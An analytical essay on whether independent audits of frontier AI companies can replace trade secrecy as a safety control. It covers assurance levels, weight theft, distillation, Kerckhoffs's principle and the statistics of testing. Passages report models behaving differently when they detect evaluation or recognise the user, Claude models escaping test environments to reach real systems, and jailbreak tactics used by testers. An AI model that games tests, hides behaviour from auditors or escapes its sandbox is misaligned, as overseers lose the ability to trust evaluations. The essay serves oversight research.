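# Third-party AI audits and trade secrecy: can independent auditing replace secrecy as a safety control?

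## What would it mean for audits to replace secrecy?

A third-party AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of an AI company's claims or practices by a body independent of that company, ending in a stated conclusion. Such checks are long established in corporate finance, aviation and food safety but new in AI. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the best current performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to a year behind the best. Frontier developers keep secret much of what bears on safety, including how they train their models and how some of their safeguards work, partly for business reasons. They also argue that some of this knowledge would help people who want to do harm, which would make secrecy itself a safety measure. If they are right, an auditor who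 sees the secrets and reports on them might provide some of the same protection.

The question is now practical because six leading companies have agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Most of the information those auditors would need is confidential.

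### Audit, evaluation, verification and assurance

People often use "audit" for any outside test of a model, which causes confusion. An evaluation is any measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as its score on a set of chemistry questions or the results of a week spent trying to trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run. An auditor uses both, and also examines how the company conducts itself, judges the findings against a standard, and signs a conclusion.

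METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Its work has since moved closer to auditing. In 2025 METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, using non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits of a frontier developer and place it at the lowest of the grades they propose.

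Documents and interviews matter because the model is not the only thing that can go wrong. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Even the best test of the model alone cannot show whether the developer's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or what staff do when it behaves worryingly.

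Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives to people who cannot check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of it, AAL-1 to AAL-4 (AI Assurance Levels), and a customer learns rather little from hearing that a company was audited without knowing the level. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor has more non-public access, relies less on the company's statements and looks more widely at the organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so auditors today have to assume some good faith on the company's part.

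### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer announces: "this model cannot help build a weapon." To keep things concrete, let the weapon be a biological one.

The sentence could mean that the model lacks the knowledge and skill to help, or that it has them but safeguards stop it from sharing them. In the second case, the developer has trained the model to refuse and runs classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. That reading can be true when the company runs the model but false when someone else runs the same model on their own computers.

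The company is in the best position to check its own model and safeguards, because it can question a version of the model that does not refuse and attack the safeguards for as long as it likes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe one such check. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a request past a model's safeguards. The method was to focus on the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and to at least match the combined results of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. This test was demanding and much better than a checklist,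 but Anthropic set the goal, chose the yardstick and announced the result, so an outsider who doubts the company's judgement has no obvious reason to trust it more afterwards.

A customer, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy access, can do much less. It can send questions and read the answers, which evaluators call black-box access. If its staff ask fifty dangerous questions and get fifty refusals, they cannot tell whether the model has no knowledge of pathogens or has a great deal and refuses to share it. A different phrasing might still get an answer. The customer can also read the system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model, but the developer decides what goes in it. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit details of method and sometimes leave outside evaluators unnamed. Developers also deliberately withhold some details of their threat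 models, which describe how an attacker might use AI to make such a weapon, so the customer cannot tell whether the tests covered the right route.

An independent auditor starts with the customer's distance from the company and needs something like the company's access. The list that Brundage and colleagues give of what auditors may need includes:

- a version of the model with minimal safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do
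- the version on sale, with every safeguard in place
- the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further
- the company's own test questions, scoring rules and logs
- internal records, and interviews with the people who run the process.

With these, the auditor can distinguish between the two readings of the claim. Biologists question the version with few safeguards and measure how much real help it gives. Fine-tuning shows whether a little more training would bring out an ability that the first round of questions missed. If the model is still of no use, the claim holds in its strong sense. Otherwise, the claim depends on the safeguards, and the auditor has to try to get past them on the version on sale, then find out whether the same safeguards cover the versions that employees use internally.

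The auditor can check the quality of the company's own tests instead of repeating them all. The research group Transluce has agreed to do this at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, though on a different subject. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work on site and review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

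An auditor can sign only a narrower claim than the one the developer announced, because no finite amount of testing can establish that a system cannot do something. An honest audit might conclude something like this: testers with specified skills spent a specified number of hours on the version on sale in November and got no substantial help from it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state openly the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop holding, which may happen soon for software that changes every few weeks.

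### Secrets and safety controls

A frontier developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up an AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Weights that a company keeps to itself are usually also a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because outsiders do not generally know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, though the legal tests are more exacting. A trade secret loses that status if it is published, but not if the company shows it to a limited party that has a duty not to pass it on. This arrangement, called confidential disclosure, makes it possible to audit a secretive company. Companies already open sensitive records to financial auditors and prospective buyers on such terms.

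A safety control is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of a harm, such as a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens or a rule that two people must approve a risky experiment. Secrecy is a safety control when the hidden thing would help somebody do harm. Many trade secrets would not, such as how a developer divides its computing budget, which would interest a rival but be useless to someone planning a poisoning. A working jailbreak is dangerous but has little commercial value to its finder's competitors. A model's weights are both valuable and dangerous, which is one reason the commercial and safety justifications for secrecy so often appear together.

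Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that some of the information relevant to the company's safety work could be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. In practice, the two concerns can be hard to separate. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed material from the published text and described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI companies are already moving dangerously fast. Readers of the published text cannot tell which reason led to the removals.

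Audits also reduce risk in a different way from secrecy. Secrecy keeps information from people who might misuse it, while an audit finds faults and reduces risk only if the company then fixes them or someone forces it to. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to internal safety practices and outside regulation, and do not suggest that it could replace either. It is therefore unclear what "replacing" secrecy with audits would involve, and people who use the phrase can mean at least three different things.

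### Three meanings of "replace"

One possibility is *audited publication*, in which developers publish what they now hide because auditors have examined it and made publication safe. The nearest example so far is gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly. Brundage and colleagues list the outside review of the safety work for that release among the promising developments in the field. This is weak evidence that audits lead to more openness, since the review was part of a release OpenAI was already preparing. The evidence would be stronger if an auditor's clearance led a company to publish something it had meant to keep secret.

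With audited publication, the public depends on the auditor only once, because anybody with the skill can check what was released. But people can copy published weights without limit, so a release cannot be undone if the auditor wrongly cleared it. Clearance also addresses only the objection that publishing is dangerous. A company that would lose a trade secret by publishing has little reason to publish merely because it would be safe. A more modest version may have better prospects. The auditor would read the full text of a safety report and check that the company cut only what it needed to cut.

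The leading companies are now moving towards what can be called *audited secrecy*, in which they show their secrets to auditors but not to the public, and the public relies on the auditor's word instead of the company's. Anthropic says that because it cannot publish everything, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The usual method is to embed an outside evaluator in the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for this role.

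Audited secrecy does not replace secrecy as a safety control. The dangerous material stays hidden from people who might misuse it, with whatever benefit that had before, but others no longer have to take the company's word about it. In exchange, a few more people know the secret and could leak it, and much depends on the auditor being competent, independent and free to speak. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public received the conclusions without much of their support. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that both companies had sought a say over what auditors publish, citing trade secrets.

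The auditor also needs access to the model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government testing institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). It may have had good reasons. But if the company decides who tests its model and what they may publish, the public is relying on the company more than it appears to be.

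In the most ambitious sense, audits would replace secrecy by creating *leak tolerance*, which means reducing the risk so far that a leak would no longer matter. Auditors find weaknesses and developers repair them, so each round leaves less for secrecy to protect. Some of this already happens. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety issues in models before release and that the developers then addressed them.

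How far repairs can limit the harm from a leak depends on what leaks. A well-built classifier may still work after its design is published, and an auditor can test this directly by giving attackers the design beforehand. Stolen weights are much worse, because the thief can run the model without the company's classifiers or monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. The claim "this model cannot help build a weapon" then holds only in its strong sense, so an auditor would have to show that the model lacks the ability even after a skilled attacker has worked on it. If the model has the ability, no improvement to the safeguards around it will make the weights safe to lose. Auditors can also inspect the company's security, and Brundage and colleagues include information security among the risks that an audit should cover. Better security makes a leak less likely but no less harmful,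 so this kind of audit strengthens secrecy without removing the need for it.

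## What does secrecy protect, and where does it fail?

How much a developer needs secrecy depends on what it is hiding. Frontier developers keep at least seven kinds of safety-relevant information secret, and each kind would interest different people.

| Secret | Whom it keeps out | Harm it can prevent | What customers, regulators and the public cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Thieves, hostile governments, rivals | Someone runs the model without safeguards or trains away its refusals | What the model can do when it does not refuse |
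| Training methods and data | Rivals | A less careful developer catches up sooner | What went into the model, and whether the developer removed dangerous material |
| Details of safeguards | People looking for jailbreaks | Attackers find the gaps sooner | Which uses the safeguards cover, and how often they fail |
| Hazardous test results | Would-be weapon makers and hackers | Someone follows instructions that the model produced in a test | How much the model helped, and how demanding the test was |
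| Compute (computing power) use | Rivals | Mostly commercial loss | How much computing power goes to safety work |
| Incidents | Attackers who would try the same thing | Copycat attacks before a fix is ready | How often things go wrong |
| Unfavourable findings | Everybody outside the company | Usually none, unless the finding describes an unrepaired weakness | Whether the company's reassurances are sound |

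The safety justification is strongest for the weights. It is weakest for unfavourable findings, where secrecy rarely protects anyone except the company.

Developers have tended to give their commercial and safety reasons for secrecy together. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" for all of these omissions. OpenAI also committed there to independent auditing, and planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. In October 2026 Anthropic was a little more specific, giving compute and training information as examples of what is commercially sensitive.

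The resulting disclosures can be lopsided. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April, has more than 240 pages, most of them about tests and observed behaviour. The card describes the training data in only a few short paragraphs, as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

### The argument for secrecy

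In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically redirects risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model that is not capable enough to fulfil them. Stolen weights would not include that redirection, so the public and restricted products would be the same to a thief.

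People steal from AI companies. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in. It can train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others had used it on their models without permission. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

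In September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of making distillation the core of their development strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*). The agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, then about three months old. According to the state newspaper Global Times, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

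The safety concern is who gains frontier abilities. An article at Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that those who copy frontier models gain their abilities without bearing the safety costs that went into them, and that those abilities may reach the Chinese military. Published training methods could similarly help a careless developer.

Distillation is a weak example for defenders of secrecy, though, because it uses the answers that a company sells, so locking up the weights doesn't stop it. A developer can hide the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which the NSA, CISA and FBI list among the things copiers extract, but then customers and outside testers lose it too. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. An independent tester who sends thousands of unusual questions could easily look like a copier, and the altered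 answers would not show how the model behaves for ordinary customers.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The best recent evidence for withholding a model comes from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, including flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company decided against general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

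About 50 organisations initially took part in Project Glasswing. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The software developer Simon Willison was not a partner and had no access to the model, but in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* he considered the risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

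Anthropic kept rather little secret in this case. It announced the model, described its abilities at length and withheld mainly the use of it.

The programme also bears on an older argument about whether to publish weaknesses at all. Publication informs attackers and defenders at the same moment, so it does more good than harm only if the defenders can act first. Security researchers usually handle this by telling the software's maker privately, waiting for a fix and then publishing. AI shortens the time available to install the fix. Axios reported Anthropic's finding that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write working attack code for a Windows flaw that was already public. Hospitals take longer than that to update their computers. Anthropic says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws, because models now find them faster than people can deal with them.

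The balance is different for a weakness in an AI model that the developer runs on its own computers. The developer can protect every user by repairing its classifier once, so it may need to keep the weakness secret only for days. But if a test shows that a model can guide somebody through making a pathogen, no similar repair can remove people's vulnerability to it, and vaccines take months at best. The details of such a result may need to stay secret for a very long time, even if the company publishes its general conclusion.

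### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One became a basic rule of security engineering: a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, so a cipher's design can leak. An army can change a key quickly, but a new cipher takes far longer to design and has to reach every unit.

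Another advantage of open designs, which probably matters more today, is that strangers can attack them and report what they break. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, came out of a public contest in which cryptographers spent years trying to break one another's entries. A secret design is tested only by its makers and the reviewers they choose.

Model weights resemble a cryptographic key. Anyone who holds them has the whole model, and few people need to hold them, so Kerckhoffs's principle gives a company good reason to guard them. Losing weights is worse than losing a key in one respect, because a stolen copy keeps working even if the company changes its own.

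A classifier used as a safeguard should still work after attackers learn what it screens for, just as a good cipher stays secure when its design is known. Anyone who uses a public product can probe its classifiers, so the developer should assume that attackers will learn roughly how they work. The classifier's weights are closer to a cipher's key, which must stay secret, because an attacker with a copy could try thousands of phrasings without the company noticing and closing the account. A developer could therefore publish what its classifiers cover, how it tested them and how often they fail, while keeping the weights to itself.

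Test questions also need secrecy, because a model that has seen them in training may pass a test it ought to fail. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria from this kind of gaming. If the questions leak, a developer or auditor can write new ones, just as one would replace a leaked key.

A hazardous test result, such as working attack code, is like the message that a cipher protects. Publishing it does harm no matter how good the rest of the system is. But a company can usually publish the test score without the hazardous details, and the score is what a customer most needs.

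Kerckhoffs's principle has little bearing on training methods and compute figures, because they are not security mechanisms. The reason for hiding them can only be to protect a competitive advantage or to slow careless rivals. But hiding training methods also prevents those rivals from copying the methods that make a model safer.

The case for secrecy is weakest for incidents and unfavourable findings. People who rely on a cipher need above all to know if someone has broken it. A short delay in disclosure makes sense while the company repairs the fault, but after that secrecy mostly protects the company from embarrassment.

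The restricted release of Mythos Preview failed in the way Kerckhoffs worried about. A handful of people in a private online forum got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its plan for the release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location using details of the company's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

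If that account is right, part of the protection depended on outsiders not knowing where to look, and that part failed immediately. The contractor's role is also a warning for auditing, because every outside party with access gives intruders another way in.

### Does obscurity buy time?

Defenders of secrecy can reply that AI safeguards are much weaker than ciphers. Even when the design of a good modern cipher is public, the best known attacks would take longer than the age of the universe. No classifier comes close to that. Developers pay outsiders for jailbreaks because they expect them to find some, and an attacker who knows how a classifier works will probably find one sooner. If a safeguard only has to hold for a few months, hiding its design may be worthwhile even though the secret will eventually come out.

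The Mythos case supports this reply up to a point. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Restricting one model could only delay the harm, but the delay was useful because the partners spent it finding flaws and starting to repair them.

Secrecy also slows some attackers much more than others. An organisation that can run 24,000 fraudulent accounts can map a classifier by trial and error even if its design is secret, but a lone amateur probably cannot. Stopping amateurs is still useful, especially for biological weapons, where one of the main fears is that AI will help people who could not have made them alone.

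Outsiders have trouble judging whether a company has used the time well. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On June 9 it released Fable 5. Anthropic may have finished the missing safeguards that week, or it may have settled for cruder ones. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. Her statement makes the second explanation more likely. That would not be a scandal, since crude safeguards can still be effective. An auditor might be able to determine which explanation is right, but a customer relying on public statements cannot.

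### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they make public, such as whether they reveal the wages they pay for data labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the first edition, in October 2023, found an average score of 37 out of 100. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last.

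The two averages are not directly comparable. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. The companies also took part to different degrees. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and four others submitted their own transparency reports, while the researchers prepared the reports for Anthropic, xAI and four more. The edition is also a year old and covers models, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, that newer ones have since overtaken.

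The Index measures only disclosure, so a high score does not show that a company's models are safe. The Index does help test the safety justification for secrecy. Knowing what a developer pays its data workers would not help anyone build a weapon, so fear of misuse cannot explain everything that companies leave out. IBM's first place shows that a large company can disclose a lot and stay in business, although IBM does not compete at the frontier and has less to lose from disclosure.

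Developers do publish some bad news. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed on its *Security* page three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. In September it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a set of case studies on subjects from hacking to biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and states that they are not typical. That choice makes sense if the aim is to warn other developers about new methods, but a regulator cannot learn from hand-picked examples how common misuse is. Brundage and colleagues point to a similar gap in safety testing, where outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a negative result.

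Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately rather than publicly, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust. Audits could likewise leave the public knowing less than before if companies come to treat telling an auditor as a substitute for telling the public. An auditor can limit this harm by reporting on what the company removed, as METR did when it judged the redactions in a 2025 Anthropic risk report justified on balance.

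### Outsiders' actions and insiders' mistakes

Secrecy stops outsiders from acting on what a company knows. But the company can still be wrong about its own model, and secrecy makes its mistakes harder for anyone else to notice.

An audit can reveal disagreements about risk that better protection for a model's weights would not. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report, along with extensive other non-public data. The section covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

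## Which safety claims can an auditor check?

METR and Anthropic disagreed about a matter of judgement, which no single test would have settled. Some safety claims are easier to check. For example, an auditor can usually find out from a company's records and staff whether it ran a promised test before releasing a model. It is much harder to establish whether the model would ever help a poisoner, because nobody can try every question.

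Developers make roughly six kinds of safety claim. They concern what a model can do, how it tends to behave, whether its safeguards hold, whether the weights and data are secure, whether the company follows its own rules, and how it used its computing power. An auditor needs different evidence for each kind.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three functions of outside assessments. In *confirmation*, the assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning tests, examining whether they measure the right thing, and following the reasoning from the results to the release decision. Because rerunning everything is expensive, assessors usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. In *robustness* work, the assessor tests the same claims with methods it chose itself, including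 attacks on the safeguards. In *supplementation*, the assessor provides expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as biologists to design a test. This is useful but is not auditing, because a biologist who designed a test can hardly give an independent opinion of it.

### What a model can do

An auditor tests a model's abilities by setting it tasks. If the model writes working attack code, the test proves that it can. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have held back. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably modest example of what a three-week audit could conclude: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Such an audit would miss abilities that take more skill to draw out.

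A developer that calls a model safe because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm needs to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Evaluators usually look for this limit by giving the model harder and harder tasks until it fails, which works only as long as they have tasks that are hard enough.

In June METR did not have enough hard tasks to set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5. Before Anthropic released the model, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set that limit quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

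METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results fitted the trend across earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this conclusion. The inference is reasonable but weaker than a measured limit, because a model that exceeded the trend on long projects might have done equally well on these tasks. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

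Models had been outgrowing METR's tests for some time. METR measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. A range from less than one working day to more than eight is too wide to show whether a model can do a week's work unaided.

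METR therefore has to keep building harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, doubling the length of the hardest tasks gains an evaluator little more than six months. The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 was more than double that of its predecessor, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months earlier. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate because it requires paying skilled people to do them. Cotra notes that METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of the long tasks.

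### How a model tends to behave

A claim about behaviour is usually a claim about frequency, for example that a model almost never deceives its users. An auditor can test such a claim by running many trials and counting the failures. Even if there are none, the model may still fail at a rate too low for the trials to detect.

Suppose the model fails at some unknown rate *p* and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

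(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. If people use the model ten million times, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures. The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these trials. The auditor would need about 30 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

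A 0.1% failure rate is good enough for some purposes. A hospital might accept a tool that misfiles one letter in a thousand if clerks do worse. But nobody would accept that rate from a model giving out useful instructions for making a pathogen.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. If the auditor produced the 3,000 trials by rewording 30 questions, they are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound is far too optimistic. If all of them were short conversations in English, they provide little evidence about how the model behaves when it works alone for six hours with access to somebody's email.

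Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which found that the model mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts from one test of its behaviour. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training against scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that auditors of such models replace the score with a restricted claim, which states only what the evidence supports after allowing for this effect.

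A model may behave differently depending on who the auditor is. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) tested Claude models on tasks where the user's identity should not have mattered, telling them they were talking to one of 280 people. When the person was a well-known AI figure, Claude's stated confidence that it would follow through on what it had just said it would do fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, it fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Invented people with addresses at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

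These effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in them. But they are hard to audit because they no longer show up in a model's written reasoning. In a comparison of 24 models, 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces mentioned who the user was, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, whose behaviour still shifted. Logging in with an ordinary account should help auditors, but models can identify some people from their writing style alone.

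In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need a way to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study of user awareness, objects that random samples of real conversations do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right. An auditor measuring how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use should sample real conversations, with users' privacy protected, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a new model cannot wait for those conversations to take place.

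When a test turns up bad behaviour, the auditor has to judge how much it matters. Anthropic says this depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. A developer can use those questions to explain away almost any bad result, which is a good reason to have an outside auditor answer them.

One partial remedy for small samples is to estimate the probability that each test question will draw a dangerous answer, instead of recording only whether it does. That probability is often tiny but not zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, then used the ten riskiest questions to measure how the worst risk grew with sample size, and extended the curve. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of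 ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but a clean run of 900 trials gives no forecast at all. The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones and that attackers do not adapt.

### Whether safeguards hold

A model's average failure rate is almost no evidence of how safe it is from an attacker who adapts. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets a dangerous answer out of a model. An auditor who tries 3,000 phrasings at random has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failure and could truthfully report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But an attacker does not choose phrasings at random. Once he finds the one that works, the model fails nearly every time he uses it, and he can post it online for others.

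The auditor therefore has to attack the safeguards instead of sampling questions. The Frontier Model Forum describes testers who write jailbreaks, wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation, or write a chemical compound in a different notation. It recommends giving testers realistic safeguards to attack and a list of known weaknesses, so that they don't waste time rediscovering those weaknesses. This adversarial testing counts as robustness work because the testers choose their own methods.

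A successful attack is firm evidence of a flaw in the safeguards, which the developer can usually fix, but an unsuccessful one proves much less. The Forum warns that results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may appear only after release, when many more people are trying. The Forum also observes that training a model to refuse often changes it only superficially, leaving the harmful ability accessible.

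Auditors could learn more by measuring how much effort it takes to break a safeguard than by recording a pass or a failure. If the same team needed two hours to break last year's safeguards and two hundred to break this year's, the safeguards have probably improved, even though the team broke both. The comparison is imperfect, because the team will have learned something in between, and other attackers may have better tools.

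### Whether weights and data are secure

Auditors have the most experience with security. Specialist firms such as NCC Group and Mandiant review companies' defences, look for misconfigured systems and run penetration tests, in which they try to break in with the company's permission. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that Anthropic was already certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and that OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls.

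With this evidence, an auditor could conclude that the company had specified controls in place during a certain period, that they worked when tested, and that a team of professional intruders failed to reach the weights in three weeks. That would reassure a hospital worried about its patients' data, but it would be much less reassuring about a hostile government, which can spend years on an attack, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. A penetration test also cannot show that nobody has already broken in, so the auditor has to search the access logs separately for signs of an earlier intrusion.

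According to Homewood and colleagues, technology companies usually advertise that they meet a standard but show the audit report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders therefore often see only the certificate and may not be able to tell whether it covers the model weights, because the scope is usually stated in the report.

### Whether the company follows its own rules

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a document describing which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Checking whether a company follows its framework is closer to ordinary auditing than anything else on the list.

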